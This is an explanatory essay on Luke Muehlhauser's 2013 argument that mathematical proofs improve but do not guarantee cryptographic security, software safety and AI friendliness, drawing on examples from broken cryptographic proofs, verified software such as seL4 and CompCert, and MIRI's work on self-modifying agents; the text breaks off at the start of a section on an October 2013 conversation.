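# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 argument that mathematical proofs improve AI safety but do not guarantee it

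## The argument of the post and its evidence from cryptography

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* is a short blog post published on 3 October 2013 by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI. Cryptographers call some of their schemes "provably secure", engineers call some software "provably safe", and critics supposed that MIRI wanted "provably friendly" AI. Friendly AI is MIRI's term for advanced AI that reliably acts in accordance with human interests. Muehlhauser argues that none of these phrases can mean what an outsider would take it to mean, but that proofs are still worth having.

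A mathematical proof is a chain of deductions from axioms to a conclusion. Proofs are about mathematical objects, so anyone who wants to prove something about a cipher or a program must first write a formal model, which describes the system and its surroundings mathematically, and a specification, which states formally and precisely what the system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving that the system, as modeled, meets the specification. Cryptographers usually settle for a conditional proof called a security reduction, which shows that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

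Muehlhauser gives three reasons to be wary of "provable security". The proof relies on a reduction to a problem that is assumed to be hard, and that assumption may be wrong. The formal requirements may leave out something that an attacker can do or find out. The proof may also contain a mistake.

### Rabin's scheme, and how to break it with its own proof

The post opens with an encryption scheme based on a class of functions that Rabin (1979) introduced in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*. The functions use a number n = p × q, where p and q are large primes. Everyone may know n, but only the key's owner knows p and q. In the simplest version, a sender encrypts a message m by computing m² mod n, the remainder when m² is divided by n.

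If n = 77, which is far too small to be secure but easy to follow, the message 10 encrypts to 100 mod 77 = 23. Four numbers below 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67) have squares that leave the remainder 23. The owner, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, finds them by taking square roots modulo 7 and modulo 11 separately and combining the results. The message needs some redundancy to show which of the four the sender meant. Someone who knows only n has no such shortcut once n has hundreds of digits.

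Rabin proved that any method of decrypting without the key can be used to factor n. Suppose a device takes 23 and returns one of its four square roots modulo 77. Someone secretly chooses 10, squares it to get 23 modulo 77, and gives the device 23. If the device returns 32, then 77 divides 32² − 10², which equals (32 − 10)(32 + 10), or 22 × 42. Since 77 divides neither 22 nor 42, one of its two prime factors must divide 22 and the other must divide 42. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77, which a computer finds quickly even for enormous numbers, is therefore one of those factors, 11. The answer 45 also reveals a factor, but 10 and 67 (which is −10 modulo 77) do not. The device has no information about which root was chosen, so each attempt succeeds about half the time. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* shows this for the general case. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is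 about one in a million.

So breaking the scheme is at least as hard as factoring n, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, point out that an unconditional security proof for any public-key protocol would also settle a major open question in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. Muehlhauser infers that "proof" means something different here than in the rest of mathematics, which is slightly wrong. Rabin's reduction is an ordinary theorem that the scheme is secure if factoring is hard, and the term "provably secure" omits that condition.

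The calculation with 10 and 32 also works as an attack if the owner of the key takes the place of the imaginary device. An attacker squares 10, sends the owner 23, and persuades her to decrypt it and send back the answer. If she sends 32, the attacker can factor 77 and from then on read everything she receives. Muehlhauser credits this observation to Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, who made it soon after Rabin's report appeared. The reduction and the attack are the same algorithm, which I find interesting and which is easy to miss in the post's brief account.

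The break is total because Rabin's guarantee is tied so closely to factoring. Nobody has shown that decrypting RSA is as hard as factoring, but nobody has found an attack of this kind on it either. Rabin's theorem remains true, but it covers only an attacker who has the public key and a ciphertext. Rivest's attacker can also get answers from the victim.

Victims can be tricked into decrypting messages for an attacker. Koblitz and Menezes illustrate the trick on another cipher, a bare form of ElGamal encryption. Cynthia wants to read a bid that her competitor Bob has sent to Alice. She adds a random quantity T to Bob's ciphertext, tells Alice that the result is an old message of her own that she has lost, and asks for the decrypted text. The altered ciphertext doesn't match anything Bob sent, so Alice's computer decrypts it. Cynthia then subtracts T to get the bid. Cryptographers responded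 to such attacks by changing the specification to require chosen-ciphertext security, which means that a scheme must stay secure even when the attacker can get any ciphertext decrypted except the target.

### Attackers outside the model

Muehlhauser's next example fits his argument less well. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt RSA messages using a server's error messages. If a server reveals whether each submitted ciphertext decrypts to correctly formatted text, an attacker can learn a little from each attempt and eventually recover the message. The format he attacked, version 1.5 of the PKCS #1 standard, had no security proof, so the attack is not a case of a proof misleading people.

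A better case is James Manger's 2001 attack on RSA-OAEP, a replacement format whose designers had claimed a proof. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) describe the attack in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. Manger used either the time a decryption took to fail or the kind of error message it returned. Both are side channels, which are information that a physical device leaks and the formal model leaves out. The post mentions two others, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation.

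The history of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, shows how long proofs and attacks can alternate. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with message authentication was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His mathematics was correct, but his model left out the padding that fills messages up to a fixed length. Two years later other cryptographers recovered plaintext by finding out whether a server had rejected a message for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. The designers patched the protocol in 2006, leaving a timing difference that they thought too small to exploit. In 2011 a new proof covered the patched version, with a warning that it might not apply where servers revealed the cause of a failure. In 2013, the year of Muehlhauser's post, AlFardan and Paterson exploited the timing difference.

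Sometimes a proof's model gets a detail of the system itself wrong. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof for the procedure by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. In his model the devices checked both coordinates, x and y, of the curve points they exchanged, but real devices checked only x. Biham and Neumann used this difference in 2018 to attack all Bluetooth implementations. An intruder replaced both y-coordinates with zero, the check still passed, and a quarter of the time the devices shared a key of zero.

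Cryptographers have tried to include side channels in their models by proving theorems about schemes that stay secure when, say, half the bits of a key leak. Koblitz and Menezes think this is hopeless because no one can promise that a real device will leak less than the theorem allows. They also note that defences interfere with one another. For example, dummy steps that hide a key from someone timing the device can expose it to someone who induces faults, because a fault in a dummy step doesn't change the output.

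### The wrong proof, and the wrong scheme

For his third reason, Muehlhauser cites *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, by Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007). He writes that they proposed a signature scheme called OMS, that Hwang and others broke it in 2009, and that the fault lay in a four-page proof of Theorem 5.1. The theorem was indeed false, but the scheme that Hwang and others broke was not OMS.

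The 2007 paper contains two schemes. In the ordered multisignature scheme (OMS), several signers attest to one message and to the order in which they signed. In the identity-based sequential aggregate scheme (IBSAS), they sign different messages, and an ordinary identifier such as an IP address serves as a public key. The security of IBSAS depended on a new problem, which its designers called M-LRSW. Their Theorem 4.5 was a reduction showing that a forger could be turned into a solver of M-LRSW. As evidence that M-LRSW was hard, they offered Theorem 5.1, a lower bound on the work needed by any "generic" attacker, one who combines and compares the elements of a mathematical group without exploiting how a computer represents them. For groups of the size they had in mind, the bound was about 2⁸⁰ steps.

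Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, solved the M-LRSW problem with two queries and simple algebra. The solver may submit numbers m to an oracle (a black box that answers questions). For each number, the oracle picks a random r and returns three group elements, the first of which is m·r·U + S, where U is public and S is secret. The solver must then produce a valid answer for a number it never submitted. Suppose it submits 1 and 2 and wants an answer for 3. The first elements of the two replies are r₁U + S and 2r₂U + S. Twice the second minus the first is (4r₂ − r₁)U + S, which still contains S, and the rest has the form that a valid answer for 3 requires. Similar weighted sums give the other two elements. The same method turns any two of a user's signatures into a forged signature on any message.

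Koblitz and Menezes read through the four-page proof, which they found turgid, and concluded that it missed this because it allowed the attacker only queries and hit-or-miss computation. It left out the possibility that an attacker could solve a pair of equations.

They also confused the two schemes when they first wrote about the case, but corrected the mistake in a version dated 9 August 2010. Muehlhauser cites their 2010 work and probably took his error from an uncorrected copy. In their corrected full version, Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the broken IBSAS scheme and offered a replacement that relies on a new assumption, which they do not claim is "particularly natural".

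According to Hwang and colleagues, the reduction was sound. The wrong proof was the one supporting the assumption, so the case illustrates Muehlhauser's first reason as much as his third.

### How often proofs fail, and why cryptographers keep them

Many other security proofs have turned out to be wrong. A 2019 survey by Koblitz and Menezes has a table of ten, all for protocols of some practical importance. Going by the table's labels, six of them appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences (the text says seven). Between two and eleven years passed before someone published the flaw. Koblitz and Menezes blame deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. Researchers repaired some of the proofs and got weaker results from others, but some schemes were completely broken. Because the table lists only known failures, it can't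 be used to estimate how likely the next proof is to be wrong, but it does show that eminent authors and a prestigious venue don't guarantee a correct proof.

Computers can help with this problem. In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program has checked every step, and researchers have produced such proofs for parts of TLS. This does not establish that the proof's model of the protocol is accurate. By early 2019, researchers had analyzed the TLS 1.3 option that lets two parties start from a shared key, using computer-aided proof, automated analysis and proofs by hand. In March of that year, Drucker and Gueron still found an attack on it that deceives a client about whom it is talking to.

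Some cryptographers thought the critics were rejecting the only suitable tool for judging whether a protocol is secure. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 reply to Koblitz on the blog In Theory, argues that experience can validate an optimisation algorithm but not a cryptographic protocol, because nobody can anticipate future attacks. Only a reduction covers every attack within a model, including those no one has thought of. In the abstract of *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) hold that constructions without proofs offer "no guarantees whatsoever", but also that proofs are only as good as their assumptions.

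The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, and that an obstacle in a proof can point to a real weakness. They object to the word "proof" and the confidence it inspires. Muehlhauser agrees in a footnote that reductions are useful but that calling them proofs misleads non-experts. The two sides still disagree about how much a reduction is worth when its assumption is new. Koblitz and Menezes consider a reduction a real contribution if the problem assumed to be hard is equivalent to one that mathematicians have studied for decades, but worth very little if someone invented the problem to make the proof work.

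### HAWK

A more worrying example of an unproved assumption than M-LRSW emerged in 2026. An international team that included Léo Ducas had designed HAWK, a digital signature scheme, to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for standardisation by the US agency NIST and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

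According to Anthropic, HAWK's security rests on the hardness of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem is, roughly, to find the rotation that carries one grid onto another. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. No one knew whether that was possible until the model did it. The attack halves the effective key size. For HAWK-256, the small version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

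In this account, the attack targeted the assumed-hard problem itself, in the particular lattice that HAWK uses, rather than exploiting a leaking device, a deceived key owner or an error in a proof. Whether the assumption was false depends on how it is stated. The attack still takes exponential time, so it does not refute the assumption that no fast general method exists, and the larger keys remain impractical to break. But people who deploy a scheme have to choose a key size, and the estimates behind HAWK's key sizes were badly wrong. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security but remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

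A hardness assumption earns trust mostly because capable people have tried and failed to refute it. Two years of expert scrutiny looked like respectable evidence, but one researcher's week of work with an AI model outweighed it. New assumptions deserve less trust than they did in 2013, at least until researchers have seriously tried to refute them with such models, and those that survive will deserve more.

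### From ciphers to friendly AI

Muehlhauser generalises from cryptography to argue that no system can be provably secure "in the strongest sense", because nobody can be completely certain that the formal requirements are right or that the proof is free of error. He then applies the same two doubts to software that engineers have verified against a safety specification, and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad abilities at or above human level.

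He expects friendliness to be the hardest of the three to specify, since the task involves a lot of philosophy and humans are "notoriously bad at philosophy". He gives no further argument, but cryptography offers some support. The standard definition of a secure signature, which dates from 1984, requires that nobody can forge your signature but not that nobody else can claim it as theirs. Koblitz and Menezes explain how this matters in an online lottery, an application nobody was thinking about in 1984. If players sign their numbers, a cheat could construct a new key under which the winner's signature also verifies, and collect the prize. In 2015 researchers caught the same weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. If a definition this narrow could miss something for decades, a definition of what is good for people will surely miss more.

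However, Muehlhauser's summary keeps only two of his three original reasons, a wrong specification and a wrong proof. It omits the unproved assumption, which he had put first. Perhaps he dropped it because verified software does not usually depend on a conjecture like the hardness of factoring. It does depend on other things that nobody has proved, such as the hardware behaving as the model describes. One could stretch "specification" to cover all of that, but a reader who goes through the two-item list will check the requirements and the logic, both of which HAWK would pass, and never ask what the proof takes for granted.

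The post's positive case is mostly modest. Muehlhauser argues that proofs give more confidence than one could otherwise have, all else equal, that they offer more precision than any other method, and that they complement testing. He adds in a footnote that MIRI does not expect to verify an entire AGI, and that perhaps only a top layer of control would be suitable for proof. The post then gives a much less modest slogan, that a Friendly AI its designers have proved correct might work, and that without a proof "it definitely won't work".

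The evidence from cryptography does not support that. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, has no security reduction to a well-studied hard problem, and people have been trying to break it for a quarter of a century. When Anthropic also had its model attack AES, the model found a faster attack on a weakened version with seven of the ten rounds, and even that requires the attacker to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages. An unproved design can therefore work, at least where thousands of experts can attack it for years before and after anyone relies on it. A self-improving AGI might not allow for that kind of trial, which would be a reason to treat it differently, but Muehlhauser does not make this argument. He says that such a system would be "world-critical", which is a strong reason to want a proof but does not show that a design without one must fail.

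## What verified software prevents and what it leaves out

A proof that a program, as modeled, meets its specification shows that the real system is safe only if three more things are true. The specification has to capture what people want, the model has to match the real machine and its surroundings, and the proof has to be correct. If all three hold, the system is safe, so in an unsafe system at least one of them must have failed. This gives an upper limit on the risk:

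P(unsafe) ≤ P(wrong specification) + P(wrong model) + P(wrong proof)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three chances are 5%, 3% and 1%. The risk is then at most 9%. Perfect proof checking would remove the last term, but that only lowers the limit to 8%. (A cryptographic scheme would need a fourth term for its hardness assumption.)

Nobody has good figures for these terms. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser asked Vassev, a software engineer who had worked with NASA, how much confidence formal methods add. Muehlhauser suggested that they might, for example, raise a space probe's chance of success from 70% to 90%. Vassev offered only an intuition that they could help reach "up to 99%". Muehlhauser did say he thought a mistake in the proof was less likely than a wrong specification.

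In the same interview, Muehlhauser presumed that nobody could yet formalise the requirement that a self-driving car never injure a pedestrian, and asked what engineers could prove instead. Vassev proposed rules such as slowing to 20 mph near a school. Even a car proven to follow that rule could hit a child at 20 mph.

MIRI's October post counts side channels as gaps in the formal requirements, which treats errors in the model of the machine as errors in the specification. But to correct a specification, engineers have to find out what people want, while to correct a model they have to find out how the machine behaves.

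### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified software is probably seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a bug in it can undo every other protection on the computer. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says it verified 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code. The machine-checked proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

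The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed version that a computer can run, and in 2009 reported a proof that the C code conforms to both. The proof pairs states of the C program with states of the specification and shows that whenever the program takes a step, the specification allows a matching one, so the kernel can never do anything the specification rules out. The model allows user programs to behave in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and no program can take it over with a buffer overflow.

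The team acknowledged that the verified code has the same bugs as its specification, but pointed out that the specification is about a third as long as the code in the same notation and easier to reason about. Working on the proof also improved the specification. The first stage led to some 300 changes in the abstract version and 200 in the detailed one, and about half of these fixed mistakes in algorithms or design. Before full verification of the C code began, student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in it. Verification exposed another 144, though serious testing would have caught some of these.

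The whole project took about 25 person-years. The team estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, including nine for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2. They expected another similar kernel to take eight person-years, including the proof.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the theorem takes for granted. The team assumes that a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, as are the 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. They originally had to trust the compiler as well, until Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, described a further proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C.

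Another proof shows that secrets do not leak, assuming that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The model leaves out timing, so the team says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case". *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, describes work on formalising a defence against timing leaks.

The seL4 developers see the proof's list of assumptions as a strength because a customer can check a few specific assumptions more easily than thousands of lines of code. They also think anyone who doubts the proof should worry about the assumptions first.

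### Rowhammer

The assumption about hardware fails on many ordinary computers. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a cell activates its whole row, and *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) explains that activating a row repeatedly disturbs the rows physically near it. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, bits in a neighbouring row can flip, even though the program never accessed that row.

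The neighbouring row may belong to another program or to the kernel. If that row holds the table that records which memory each program may use, a flipped bit could give an attacker access to memory that the kernel was supposed to protect.

Kim, Daly and colleagues demonstrated the fault, now known as rowhammer, on commercially available chips in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). According to *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of that work, they found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013.

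Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, point out that the Rowhammer hardware fault violates a core assumption of the usual mathematical models of programs, that reading or writing one memory location leaves the others alone. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an attacker who rapidly changes memory cells 1 and 3, causing a physical disturbance that changes cell 2. Even a flawless proof that a program can't change cell 2 would not prevent this, because the proof relies on that assumption.

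The specification required the isolation that people wanted, and the logic was correct. The error was in the model of the hardware, which may have become wrong only as manufacturers packed memory cells closer together. The oldest faulty module in the tests dated from 2010, a year after the first seL4 proof. A proof can therefore lose its value even if nobody changes the program or finds a mistake.

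Researchers can add a fault to the model once they know about it. Berger and Naseredini have treated rowhammer formally, but only twelve years after the experiments, and they note that it still had no widely established formal framework.

### Where the bugs were

Two groups of researchers have searched for bugs in verified software, and their results are the best evidence for both parts of Muehlhauser's argument, that mathematical proofs improve safety and that they do not guarantee it.

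Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate C code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a number calculated from the program's final variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If two numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually shows which. The hard part was ensuring that every test program had only one correct result, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined.

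"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

The first mistranslation in CompCert involved the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should give 1, but CompCert produced 0. This bug and five like it were in front-end code that the proof did not cover.

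Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the oversized numbers, so no incorrect program resulted. A wrong model doesn't always do harm, which is one reason the three-term sum can overstate the risk.

The middle end of a compiler rewrites code to make it more efficient. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert after about six CPU-years of testing. They had designed Csmith mainly to find such bugs, so finding none is strong evidence for the proof. However, Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the evidence does not cover code that uses them. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of the front-end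 code that had contained bugs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied software that keeps data consistent across several computers even when machines crash. They spent more than eight months on three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and ran it while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

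They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and other resources (the "shim layer") | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The protocols for keeping the computers consistent | 0 |

The protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly, and they are what the developers had verified.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. In another bug, a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000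 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use.

In the three-term bound, these 11 bugs belong under the term for a wrong model. Fonseca and colleagues found only 16 bugs and did not look for any in the operating system or the hardware, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere. But a developer who checked only the requirements and the logic would have missed most of the bugs they found.

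One specification bug was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the consistency guarantee differently. The omission would still matter to anyone who built an application that relied on the usual understanding of that guarantee.

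The worst tool bug was also in IronFleet. Its build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. After a crash, the build tool would accept any program as correct without a proof, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

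Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the verifier lets it through. If a certain mistake had a 20% chance of being in the code, and verification had an independent 5% chance of missing it, the chance of both would be 1%. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but its code had no matching mistake. The shim layer has no such second check, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a bug.

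For comparison, they reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do much more and have far more users. Even so, size alone probably doesn't explain why the verified systems had no protocol bugs.

Developers can test the parts that a proof leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They also found a way to test a specification by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether verification still succeeds. seL4's developers cite the CompCert result with approval but still test their own kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

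Verifying a design without verifying the code gives weaker protection. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but most programmers who use Raft write ordinary unverified code. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis describes bugs in such programs and blames their programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a reason to stress what proofs miss. But it also thinks that programmers without a formal specification would produce vastly more bugs.

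### Choosing what to prove

Two months before the October post, Muehlhauser collected warnings about formal methods in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. There he described what he called a common view of AI reliability. Testing gives some confidence in any system, but engineers can do more with a system whose workings they can inspect. Many of the most powerful AI methods, such as neural networks, are among the hardest to inspect. Systems that reason with explicit logical statements are usually easier to inspect, and some are suitable for formal verification. Muehlhauser wondered whether this advantage would hold in a system with 100,000 rules.

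Muehlhauser quotes a 1993 paper by Fox, who argued that a formal guarantee can "only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate" the conditions and hazards that the system will meet. Fox thought anticipating these was hard enough in a closed system, where the designer can in principle know everything that affects performance. All real systems are open to some degree. Fox also listed ways in which a system's surroundings can undermine correct software, including temporary faults that corrupt data.

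The later evidence fits Fox's point. CompCert did best in the compiler's middle end, which is nearly closed because it takes in one program and outputs another. The verified distributed systems had to deal with networks and disks, and most of their bugs arose there. An AI that acts in the world would be far more open than either.

Muehlhauser also quotes advice from Bowen and Hinchey, whose maxim was that development should be "as formal as possible, but not more formal". They wrote in 1995 that most successful projects apply formal methods only to critical parts. Even in CICS, often cited as a major success for formal methods, developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

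The October post applies the same idea when it suggests verifying only an AGI's top layer of control, and refers to a 2013 proposal by the computer scientist Michael Fisher and colleagues. Their design separates the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions from the parts that sense and move. In a vehicle, for example, ordinary control software does the steering and turns sensor readings into simple statements such as "there is an obstacle ahead". A program called a rational agent takes these statements as its beliefs and chooses what to do, given its goals. Because the agent is small and its reasoning is explicit, a tool called a model checker can check every choice it could make under the beliefs it might receive.

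A proof can establish that an agent never chooses an action it believes will cause harm, but the system may still cause harm if the agent's beliefs are false or its controls don't do what it intends. If a self-driving car's camera misses a pedestrian, the agent may drive on and hit her without violating the theorem.

Fisher's approach makes verification much more practical and would rule out one especially worrying kind of failure, in which an AI knowingly chooses to do harm. But it leaves much of the system unverified, and Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at the boundary between verified and unverified parts. It also requires a decision-making layer that people can separate out and read, which a neural network trained to go directly from observations to actions doesn't have.

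## Why MIRI worked on proofs without expecting a guarantee

Muehlhauser was answering critics who thought MIRI was promising perfection. One example is *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post from when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute (SI). It refers to the institute's "own provably friendly AGI" and predicts that rival projects will finish sooner. It favors a 40% chance of achieving a design that is 40% safe over a 10% chance of one that is 100% safe. The products are 16% and 10%, so the preference is sensible if MIRI really was holding out for 100%.

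### What Yudkowsky had written

In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that people often accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow, of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase. Muehlhauser thought that if Yudkowsky had ever used it, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world.

On 16 October 2014, MIRI added four passages to the footnote, after a reader pointed out several that might have caused the confusion. In an October 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase, and in a comment the same month he mentioned a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". That December he described programmers creating a mind that makes "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and said he saw no other way to hit a target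 as narrow as Friendly AI. The clearest passage is a 2005 mailing-list comment in which he explained what he wanted proofs for.

The denial is accurate for the exact phrase, but "provably correct Friendly AI" is so similar that a reader could understandably confuse the two. Muehlhauser's guess looks right on the substance, since three of the four passages are about an AI changing itself and none contains a promise of a theorem about what the AI will do to the world. The critics were wrong about what MIRI hoped to prove, but they were right that Yudkowsky thought a great deal depended on proof.

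### A million rewrites

Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code, possibly a huge number of times. Suppose that each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a million rewrites is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk from each rewrite would have to be about one in a hundred million. Testers would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites.

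Now suppose the AI makes a rewrite only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the rewrite is acceptable, and that a reliable program checks each proof. If the axioms are true, all million conclusions are true. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, that chance adds at most 1 percentage point to the total risk, however many rewrites the AI makes.

In the 2005 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the critical property of a proof is that, if its axioms are consistent, ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten. He said this property was not certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. Consistency isn't quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. He took his model from processor design, where no known algorithm could prove a whole chip correct unaided, but people can choose the intermediate results and let a machine verify the proof. He hoped that an AI at least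 as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites.

MIRI also made the argument in June 2013, four months before Muehlhauser's post, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft paper. MIRI denied that proof is about "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling" and replaced the condition that the axioms be consistent with the better condition that they be true. It added that an AI's early self-modifications would happen inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment that is well suited to proofs. Chips are somewhat less deterministic than that, as rowhammer showed a year later. A hardware fault could occur during any rewrite, so each rewrite would again carry a small independent risk, though running the check on several separate machines would reduce it.

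If programmers give an AI the wrong goal, and the AI proves before each rewrite that the new version will keep that goal, the mistake will persist through all million rewrites. The proofs stop one kind of risk from growing with the number of rewrites, but they don't make the original AI any safer.

Formal proof is also not the only way to stop risks from accumulating. Suppose a score X between 0 and 1 measures how well an AI is working, where 0 means a disaster from which it never recovers. Suppose also that the AI takes a step only if the expected value of X afterwards is at least its current value, which makes X what mathematicians call a submartingale. Because X can never exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time, which is at least its starting value. An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never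 reaching 0, even if every step carries some risk. It is hard to find a score with this property for a real AI, and to show that it has the property, without relying on tests that a major rewrite of the AI would make obsolete.

### Can an AI trust its own proofs?

The paper behind the announcement reported research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most obvious design conflicts with a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the successor will act only after proving, from the same axioms, that the act is safe. The AI can't check every future act in advance, so it needs to prove in general that any act those axioms prove safe is safe. By Löb's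 theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can already prove the statement. So an AI that could prove the general claim could also prove that every act is safe, including disastrous ones. It could instead give its successor weaker axioms and prove that any act those axioms prove safe is safe, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and they had only a "very crude" extension to agents that reason with probabilities.

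Some readers doubted that this work would matter. One pointed out that the Chinese economy is also a self-improving system, and asked why MIRI's model was more relevant to safe AI than that one or billions of others. Yudkowsky conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on Löb's theorem would bring Friendly AI closer. But he thought the field had to start somewhere, and that people learn more from a problem precise enough that they can tell when a proof fails than from purely verbal argument. That is a reasonable defence of an early research project, but it doesn't support the claim that an unproved AI "definitely won't work".

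### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, three weeks after the post, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with three people who doubted it. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a co-founder of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

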